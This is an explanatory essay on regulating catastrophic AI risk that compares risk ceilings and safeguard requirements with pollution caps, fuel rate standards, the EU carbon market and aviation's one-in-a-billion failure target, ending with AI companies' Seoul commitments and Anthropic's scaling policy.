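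A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers would do much more if they weren't worried about safety. If they aren't holding back, safety work simply reduces risk. The objection is weaker now than in 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026 over safety concerns. But brief pauses don't show how much faster the companies would go if their models were safer.

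### Did human feedback speed up AI?

The best-known dispute over offsetting in AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards making AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Trammell suggests that RLHF may be a case of offsetting, because more reliable models may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

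In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have developed it as it became more valuable. In a later footnote, he offered a "wild" guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

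He also thought the work had benefits that would justify some acceleration. Researchers need a basic method before they can study how it fails and build something better. If researchers had avoided making models useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have been more abrupt once they noticed.

A critic commenting on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI research equaled that of an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The critic argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control. If that is right, ChatGPT is a fairly clear case of offsetting, because a safety improvement removed an obstacle to mass release.

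Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that a version trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic later said that Sydney, the erratic chatbot Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine, seemed commercially unviable without RLHF. But this argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

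The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The critic was comparing an extra $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted that an increase of 2 to 5% was plausible, and guessed that it would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would have perhaps three to five times the effect of typical AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

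For a direct comparison, commenters looked to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but others noted that the second model might also have used different underlying data. Even this comparison would only show how much RLHF improved a model, not what model OpenAI would have released without RLHF or how many people would have used that model.

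RLHF probably made chatbots easier to sell, and Christiano's argument that others would soon have developed it is a good reason to doubt that it advanced AI by years. But we can't calculate *e* from this debate. We would need to know how much RLHF reduced the risk per use and how much extra use and capability it caused, and an estimate of acceleration in weeks provides neither.

### The missing measurement

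As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of offsetting by AI developers. Recent work consists of theoretical models and a laboratory experiment. Gan's model of risk ceilings, for example, takes its estimate of how productive safety research is from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example, and contains no observations of how companies respond to safer technology. In the experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, volunteers recruited mainly from South Africa and Poland made the decisions in a game.

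*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) is also theoretical. It models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can backfire, while suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. A rule for one company can change what another builds, which is a reason to study the whole supply chain.

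Nobody has observed what AI developers would have built, released and sold without a given safeguard. Researchers could estimate the equivalent for seat belts because dozens of states passed laws in different years. Such comparisons are harder for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, they adopt each other's methods quickly, and they often release a model in many countries at once. A company's internal records could help if it wrote down its planned release date, capability level and number of users before it knew whether a new safeguard would work. Researchers could then compare that plan with what the company did afterwards, but they would still have to separate the effect of the safeguard from changes in demand and competition.

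## What do emission caps and technology standards show?

Air pollution regulators have decades of experience with both kinds of rule, and they can count the results in tons. They use three main instruments. A technology standard names the equipment a plant must install, such as a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust. A rate standard limits pollution per unit of output. A cap limits the total that all plants together may emit in a year. Each has a counterpart in the imagined release of a model that knows dangerous biology:

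| Instrument | Rule for a power station | Rule for the AI company | If output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology standard | Install this scrubber | Run these filters | The total can double |
| Rate standard | Emit at most so much per unit of electricity | Let at most 1% of jailbreaks succeed | The total can double |
| Cap | All plants together emit at most so many tons a year | Keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event below 1 in 10,000 | The total must stay within the limit |

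The Hunter coal plant in Utah illustrates the last column. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that the plant emitted about 4,500 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2024 and more than 8,000 in 2025. Its owner attributed the increase to generating much more electricity and said the plant still complied with every limit that applied to it.

### Cheaper driving and the rebound effect

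Energy economists call offsetting the rebound effect, which is the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people use more of what has become cheaper. If a more efficient engine should cut a driver's fuel use by 10%, but the driver covers more miles and saves only 8%, the rebound is 20%. In the elasticity model, *e* is then about 0.2.

*The rebound effect in road transport* (Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek, 2018) combined 74 studies and found an average rebound of 10 to 12% in the short run and 26 to 29% in the long run, once people have had time to change their cars, homes and jobs. At the long-run figure, halving the fuel a car needs per mile would cut total fuel use by about 40% instead of 50%. Small and Van Dender (2007) estimated a long-run rebound of 22% for American states between 1966 and 2001, but only about 11% at the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001.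 Richer drivers worry less about fuel costs, so cheaper driving changes their habits less.

The rebound is larger where people have been using less energy than they want. In some low-income British homes, efficient heating saved almost no energy, because residents who had kept their rooms cold to save money now kept them warm. Estimates of the rebound are also higher, averaging 41 to 52%, when they include the energy that goes into whatever else households buy with their savings.

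All these responses depend on the user paying for the energy. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, point out that a rule reducing the carbon in fuel has no direct rebound effect, because drivers don't pay for carbon. Most AI safeguards resemble cleaner fuel more than a more efficient engine. A filter makes each query less dangerous without making it cheaper, and running the filter costs money. The estimates for cars are therefore a better guide to the effects of more efficient computing than to the effects of safer models.

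### How a limit on a rate can raise the total

In 2007, California launched a rule that limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy across all the fuel a company sells. Holland and his co-authors proved that such a rule can increase total emissions.

Suppose petrol emits 100 kg of carbon dioxide per unit of energy and ethanol emits 60 kg. A company sells 100 units of petrol and 10 of ethanol, so it emits 10,600 kg, or about 96 kg per unit. A new standard limits the average to 90 kg per unit. The company could comply by cutting its petrol sales to 30 units, which would reduce its total emissions to 3,600 kg. It could also comply by selling 96 units of petrol and 32 of ethanol, but its total emissions would then rise to 11,520 kg.

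The company has a reason to expand ethanol because each unit is 30 kg below the standard, which makes room for three units of petrol at 10 kg above it. It will therefore sell ethanol for less than it costs to make. In a competitive market, the price of each fuel becomes

price = marginal cost + *λ*(*β* − *σ*),

where *β* is the fuel's emissions per unit, *σ* is the standard and *λ* is what the company would pay to emit one more kilogram within the rule. For petrol the last term is positive and works as a tax. For ethanol it is negative and works as a subsidy, even though ethanol also emits carbon. Total emissions rise if the subsidy adds more carbon than the tax removes. This can happen when sales of the cleaner fuel respond much more strongly to price, or when the standard is lax. In the example, the subsidy per unit is three times the tax.

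A limit on carbon per unit of energy can raise total emissions, but this is probably uncommon. Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard for American petrol and ethanol and found an increase unlikely. Under one set of assumptions, a 10% cut in carbon per unit of energy reduced total emissions by 45%. The more likely problem was expense. That 10% cut cost between $307 and $2,272 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The same reduction would have cost $60 to $868 a ton under a rule that divided a company's emissions by its past energy sales instead of its current ones. Because past sales can't change, that rule works as a cap on the company's emissions.

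Their result applies to any rule that limits a rate when the aim is to limit a total. Suppose a regulator allows the imagined AI company one dangerous answer per million queries, and its model gives 2,000 in a billion queries, twice the limit. The company then puts the model into a popular homework app, which brings another 1.5 billion queries and 300 more dangerous answers. The rate falls to 0.92 per million and the company passes, although the number of dangerous answers has risen by 15%. A limit on the share of jailbreaks that succeed is harder to get around by adding ordinary queries. But a company could still lower that share by including many weak attacks in the test, so regulators who use rates need to control what counts in the denominator.

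### The American cap on sulphur dioxide

In the 1970s, the US government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. Power companies complied partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which carried the gas away from nearby towns. Schmalensee and Stavins explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind. The limit applied to the air near each plant, so companies could meet it by moving the pollution.

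In 1990, Congress passed a law to limit total sulfur dioxide emissions, aiming to cut them by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. From 1995, the law covered the 263 generating units that polluted most. From 2000, it covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel power plants in the continental United States, and capped their combined emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980.

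The government gave plants allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and every plant needed enough allowances to cover its emissions. A plant that cut its pollution cheaply could sell its spare allowances or save them for a later year. A plant that ran short could buy more or pay a fine of $2,000 per uncovered ton, well above even the peak price of an allowance. Compliance was nearly 100%.

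Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Emissions per unit of coal power roughly halved. Growth offset part of that improvement, as it could have under a rate standard, but the cap limited how much it could offset. Saved allowances let plants exceed the target of 8.95 million tons for a few years, and they reached it in 2007.

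The programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year. Schmalensee and Stavins cite studies that estimate it saved between 15% and 90% compared with rules that prescribed how plants must cut pollution. Companies could choose their own methods. Among the first 263 units, 52% mainly switched to lower-sulphur coal or blended it in, which produced 59% of the reductions. About 10% installed scrubbers, which produced 28%. A law requiring scrubbers everywhere would have given plants no reason to buy cleaner coal.

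The cap programme produced about two-thirds of the early reductions in emissions, and cheaper rail freight produced the rest. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, and emissions were already falling before the programme began. Cheaper coal would also have reduced the cost of a more prescriptive law.

Congress set the cap without a credible estimate of the benefits at different levels. It chose a politically attractive round number, short of the point where further cuts were thought to become much more expensive. The benefits turned out to be worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year, and more than 95% came from preventing illness and death caused by fine particles, which had not been the law's main purpose. The cap worked despite Congress's mistake about the benefits because the government only had to count tons of emissions.

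Its main defect was that it couldn't adapt. When scientists learned how harmful the particles were, the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to lower the cap. The agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule in 2005, but a court struck that rule down in 2008. A replacement restricted trading between states, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents. Emissions kept falling, to 0.60 million tons in 2024 according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025), but by then the 1990 cap contributed little to the decline. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) attributes the later declines to several emission programmes and to trends in the power industry. Reilly found that in 2025, as coal generation grew by 13%, sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by 18% to 705,000 tons. That is about 8% of the 1990 cap, so the cap did nothing to prevent the increase.

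### The European waterbed

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, also caps total emissions and lets companies trade allowances. For years, this frustrated governments with more ambitious climate policies, because the emissions they cut could reappear elsewhere. Suppose the cap allows 100 tons and one country closes a coal plant that would have emitted 10. Other companies can buy the plant's 10 unused allowances and emit the 10 tons elsewhere or later. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place makes another place rise. For the same reason, a better filter does not lower total risk under a binding ceiling.

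The EU partly repaired this with a reserve that takes surplus allowances off the market. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)* (2026), by a Dutch consultancy, describes the rules. Each year, officials count the unused allowances in circulation:

- If there are more than 1,096 million, the EU withholds 24% of that number from its auctions over the next twelve months.
- If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds everything above 833 million.
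- If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

Since 2023, the EU has also permanently cancelled any allowances the reserve holds above a threshold, which has been 400 million since 2024. When a country closes a coal plant, more allowances go unused, so more enter the reserve and the EU cancels more. Perino (2018) recognised in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that this made the cap depend on what happened in the market. The EU has cancelled about 3.4 billion allowances. The think tank Sandbag (2026) counted 892 million allowances in circulation at the end of 2025. At that level, the reserve takes in every additional unused allowance.

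The repair is temporary because it relies on a large surplus. CE Delft expects the reserve to stop taking in allowances around 2030, after which extra cuts will again make room for other emitters. The EU has also weakened the mechanism. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed ending cancellation, which CE Delft estimated would let the reserve grow to about 800 million allowances and add about 400 million tons of carbon dioxide. In October, negotiators instead agreed to raise the cancellation threshold to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). If CE Delft's projection is right, that leaves only about 100 million allowances to cancel. The Commission has also proposed slowing the cap's yearly decline from 4.4% to 3.7% for 2031 to 2035, according to ICAP, an international partnership on carbon markets.

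An AI regulator could create a waterbed effect by giving several developers one shared ceiling. If one developer halved its risk, the others could add up to the same amount. Separate ceilings would stop risk from shifting between developers, though each developer could still shift risk among its own models. A regulator could also copy the cancellation rule by lowering the ceiling whenever developers stayed well below it.

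But CE Delft describes how automatic tightening can go wrong. Companies often save allowances because they expect a shortage. The rules count those savings as a surplus, so the EU cancels more allowances, which worsens the shortage and encourages companies to save even more. An AI developer that kept its risk far below the ceiling as a precaution might similarly lose that safety margin to automatic tightening, and decide to use its full allowance next time.

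### When is a fixed limit worth its cost?

A cap guarantees a level of pollution, but the cost of meeting it isn't known in advance. Regulators can instead charge for each ton emitted, which limits the cost of each ton avoided but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares these two uncertainties.

Suppose cutting pollution proves more expensive than the regulator expected. Under a cap, companies must make the full reduction at the higher cost. Under a charge, they make fewer cuts and pay the charge on the rest. Let *b* be how quickly the harm from each extra ton rises as pollution grows, *c* how quickly the cost of each further cut rises, and *s*² the variance of the regulator's error about costs. In the simplest version of Weitzman's model, the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is

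*s*²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²).

A cap is better when *b* is larger than *c*. If a river can absorb some poison but slightly more would kill all the fish, a regulator should cap the amount released. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, builds up over many decades, so a single year's excess barely changes the harm from each ton. This is why many economists prefer a carbon tax to a cap. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison unless it is related to uncertainty about costs.

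If a catastrophe would be equally bad whenever it happened, raising its yearly chance from 1 to 2 in 20,000 adds as much expected harm as raising it from 10 to 11 in 20,000. Then *b* is zero, and Weitzman's formula favours a charge on risk rather than a ceiling. Great uncertainty about AI risk therefore doesn't by itself justify a ceiling.

A ceiling has a stronger justification if society considers risk above a certain level intolerable at any price, as British nuclear regulators do above 1 in 10,000 a year, because the harm then rises steeply at that level by definition. For the largest catastrophes, a charge would also amount to a ban. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing a thousand people would carry a charge of $500,000 a year, which a large AI company could easily pay. For the same chance of killing everyone alive, the charge would be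 about $4 trillion a year, which no company could pay. Weitzman's argument also supports fixed limits on things that make risk rise abruptly, such as a model's ability to complete the last difficult step in making a weapon.

### A ceiling without a meter

The sulphur dioxide cap was easy to enforce because a monitor could measure each plant's emissions in the chimney. No instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the absence of catastrophes is weak evidence that the chance is low. If five developers each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe is 99.5%. If each has a yearly risk of 1 in 100, the chance is still about 61%. A regulator who relied on this record would probably not detect a breach until a catastrophe happened.

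Errors are also harder to correct under a risk ceiling than under an emission cap. Congress could have badly misjudged the harm from sulphur dioxide and its cap would still have helped, because fewer tons were better in any case. A risk ceiling limits the estimated harm itself, so if the estimate is ten times too low, a company can pose ten times the permitted risk while appearing to comply. A power company that emits too much one year can compensate by emitting less the next, but a developer cannot make up for an irreversible catastrophe. A cap on training compute would be more like an emission cap, because computation can be counted.

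Letting AI companies trade unused risk would be especially risky. One ton of sulphur dioxide is much like another, although its harm depends partly on where it lands. But two companies could each estimate a 1 in 20,000 risk using entirely different methods, and the company with the most optimistic estimate would appear to have the most unused risk to sell. AI regulators therefore can't expect to reproduce the savings that trading brought to pollution control. They could still let each company choose its own safeguards, but only where they can test whether those safeguards work.

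The problem with rate standards also applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on direct measurement. The American cap also gives regulators good reason to seek, from the start, the power to lower a ceiling, since a limit that is strict when legislators write it may soon restrict nobody.

The pollution programmes also offer a way to handle missing evidence. In 2025, a Texas coal plant's reported sulphur dioxide emissions almost quadrupled, to about 17,000 tons. Its owner, NRG Energy, told Reilly that a monitor had broken down and that EPA's rules for filling in missing data had made the plant report more than it emitted. If that is right, the rules give operators a reason to keep their monitors working, because missing data can raise their official totals. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a filter blocks nothing until the developer provides recent test results.

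## How is aviation's one-in-a-billion target set and demonstrated?

Aviation regulators set limits on accident probabilities that are too low to measure before an aircraft enters service. US law requires manufacturers to design an airliner's systems so that each catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally count as catastrophic.

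The law itself contains no number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, supplies one in an advisory circular, which describes an acceptable way to comply but isn't binding. In the latest version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" means a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Less severe conditions have looser limits:

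| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people killed or seriously hurt | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

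These limits form a risk ceiling of the kind Caputo and colleagues describe, in which worse harms have lower maximum probabilities. The limits are approximate because data on how often components fail are imprecise. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure causes a catastrophe, even if they calculate that a vital component fails only once in a trillion hours. This rule is a safeguard requirement because manufacturers must provide some protection against each failure, however small the estimated risk.

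### Where the number came from

British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, while setting standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA describes their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours.
2. About 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so these accidents should happen less than once per 10 million hours.
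3. An aircraft had no more than about 100 system failure conditions that could be catastrophic, so each could have a hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion per hour.

The regulators originally limited only the total for all catastrophic system failures. They added the third step after finding it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the numbers haven't changed since.

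The derivation starts from the accident rate of the time and a rough estimate of how many accidents aircraft systems caused, so it does not show that one in a billion is the risk society ought to accept. The FAA adopted such numbers mainly to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. The target therefore resembles a limit on marginal risk with a fixed baseline.

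The figure of 100 conditions was also an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its total risk from them would be three times what the British regulators intended. Many conditions may be well below the limit, but limiting each one doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the intended level.

The FAA says the values aren't goals or expectations for accident rates. It keeps them because airliners' safety record in service remains acceptable. That record also reflects backup systems, inspections and engineering judgement, so it can't show how much the values contributed.

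### Building the number from parts

A manufacturer begins by listing what the aircraft and its systems do. For each function, engineers consider what would happen if it stopped working or malfunctioned, and classify the severity. This classification determines the probability limit and the amount of evidence the manufacturer needs. A design review may be enough for a minor failure condition, while a catastrophic one usually needs a detailed analysis that combines calculation with judgement.

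Engineers often make the calculation with a fault tree, working backwards from the catastrophe to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, provided the failures are independent. If any one of several combinations is enough to cause the catastrophe, they add the probabilities of those combinations, which is accurate when all of them are small.

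Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and the pilots need at least one of them to steer. Each system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour, and both are working at the start of a one-hour flight. The chance of losing both is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

Now suppose the second system is a standby that mechanics test every 1,000 hours, and nobody notices if it fails between tests. On an average flight, there is about a 0.5% chance that it has already failed. The chance of losing both systems rises to about 1 in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. The manufacturer could fix this by adding a sensor that alerts the pilots when the standby fails, or by having mechanics test it at least every 20 hours.

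A common cause can introduce a larger error into the calculation. Suppose 1% of the failures in the first hydraulic system come from events that also disable the second, such as a fire where their pipes run side by side. The chance of losing both is then at least 1 in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times the limit and 1,000 times the result for independent failures. A third hydraulic system would hardly help if its pipes ran through the same place.

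The FAA therefore expects engineers to look for common causes of failure by examining equipment that sits close together, studying outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and searching for shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. A manufacturer must show that a set of failures is independent before it can multiply their probabilities. If it can't, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, which must not cause a catastrophe.

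The FAA tightened its rules on hidden failures in 2024. According to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), manufacturers could previously certify an aircraft even if a hidden failure plus one more failure could cause an accident. They must now show that designing out such a combination is impractical. If it is, the hidden failure may be present no more than one-thousandth of the time, and while it is present, the chance of a catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.

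A design can meet the one-in-a-billion limit and still break these newer rules. In an FAA worked example, seven combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophe, with a total probability of about 0.9 in a billion per flight-hour. But one hidden failure would be present 0.4% of the time, four times the maximum. Another hidden failure would leave the aircraft dependent on components that fail too often. The newer rules prevent manufacturers from relying too heavily on one layer of protection just because the calculated total is low.

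### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Testing a complete system for long enough would avoid these assumptions about independence. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is *e*⁻ᵞ, where γ = *λn*. After a test with no failures, the upper limit on *λ* at 95% confidence is the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. That chance is 5% when *λn* is about 3, so the limit is

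*λ* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would wait to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

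A fault tree avoids this problem because engineers can test its components. To show that a pump fails no more than once per 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 pumps can complete in about four months. But multiplying the pumps' failure rates gives the right answer only if the pumps fail independently, and testing their independence to the one-in-a-billion level would again take billions of hours.

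*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs. If an observer knows nothing about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%, and the chance that it will run for another billion hours is about one in a million. Greater confidence has to come from earlier knowledge, such as the record of similar designs.

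### Software without a failure probability

Software fails when its instructions are wrong for the situation it encounters, not because it wears out, and every copy has the same mistake. Three computers running the same program protect an aircraft against a broken chip, but a bug can disable all three at once.

One response is to have separate teams write different versions of the program. Butler and Finelli considered a system with three versions, each of which makes an error once in a million runs, with one run per second. The system fails if two or more versions make an error on the same run. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

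Experiments gave little support for the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder to handle, so if one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too.

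Finding and fixing bugs also improves reliability less as testing goes on. In tests of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause failures most often first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once per 5,000 years of running.

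The aviation industry considered setting numerical limits for software errors and decided against it. Its software standard, DO-178, explained that existing methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it. Developers instead follow processes that become stricter with the severity of a possible failure. DO-178C, the version published in 2011, sets these requirements:

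| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every branch, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | The program's high-level requirements |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The analysis of a flight computer can therefore include a probability that its chips fail but not a probability that its program is wrong, so the ceiling applies to the chips and required safeguards cover the program. The FAA similarly requires particular design features or reliability tests for emergency exits and lighting, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for it to define scenarios and calculate a probability. The FAA's analysis of outside events also leaves out sabotage. That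 omission would be more serious if regulators copied the method for AI, where deliberate misuse is a central concern.

Littlewood and Strigini objected that the industry demanded a very low failure probability but accepted evidence that couldn't establish it. A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't show how often the finished program will fail. They considered a method that had produced a sufficiently reliable program in all *n* attempts. Without other evidence, the chance that the next program is also reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next program still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

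Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic conclusion still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test software could recognise a wrong answer. There was also still little evidence on how well the recommended processes worked.

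Some engineers thought that asking for probabilities of design errors wasted resources and encouraged self-deception. Others cited Littlewood and Strigini's own arguments to defend certification based only on process. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation can be useful even if it shows that nobody has good grounds for confidence. Regulators could then refuse approval or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk, which is more honest than treating compliance with a process as proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

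### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air. This triggered MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software worked as Boeing had specified, so a stricter search for coding errors wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

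The safety assessment had gone wrong when Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The probability limit for a major condition is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one, and a single failure is allowed to cause a major condition. Boeing could therefore let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

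Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to a later congressional investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, so the pilots didn't face the stall warning and the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the crews who crashed had faced.

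Assumptions about pilots can largely determine the calculated risk of a crash. Suppose a sensor fault triggers the system once per 100,000 flight-hours. The fault causes no crashes if every crew responds correctly, but if one crew in a hundred responds too late, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 million per flight-hour, 100 times the limit. The FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. Manufacturers may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the response doesn't overload them.

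After the crashes, Congress ordered the FAA to improve how manufacturers document failures and pilot response times. In its 2024 circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if a crew reacts late or does nothing. This makes a manufacturer less likely to overlook a slow response, but the severity rating still depends on human judgement about how a crew will behave.

Regulators don't always act on alarming estimates. After the 737 MAX's first fatal crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime if MCAS remained unchanged. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

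### More flights, more permitted accidents

Because the limit is a rate per flight-hour, it permits more accidents as traffic grows. Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, or about 80 million flight-hours if the average flight lasts two hours. The original British allowance of one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours would then permit eight accidents a year, or 16 if traffic doubled. To keep the number at eight, regulators would have to cut the limit for each failure condition to one per 2 billion flight-hours.

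Accidents have stayed below the allowance. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in 2024, fewer than the eight a year allowed under the British figure for system failures alone. The allowance alone therefore can't explain aviation's safety record. Pilot training and the lessons from accident investigations probably contributed much of the improvement.

The number of aircraft of a single model in service also matters. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If one system has a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of failing catastrophically, the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. With 10,000 aircraft, each flying the same number of hours, the chance is about 63%.

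The FAA defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. This definition becomes stricter as a fleet grows, while the numerical limit stays at one in a billion per hour. A model with a large enough fleet could therefore meet the numerical limit and still violate the verbal definition. The FAA warns manufacturers that meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.

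The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

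## Have AI companies committed to ceilings or to safeguards?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the broadest joint promise AI companies have made about risk limits. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

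The companies could define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place, so they did not have to set risk ceilings, even though the promise seems to call for them. The imagined company could keep the promise with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, or with a rule that any model with dangerous knowledge of biology must have filters. The commitments were voluntary, and each company judged for itself which safeguards were adequate.

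The wording was broad enough to fit policies that some companies already had. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. All three companies set capability thresholds that trigger safeguards.

### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

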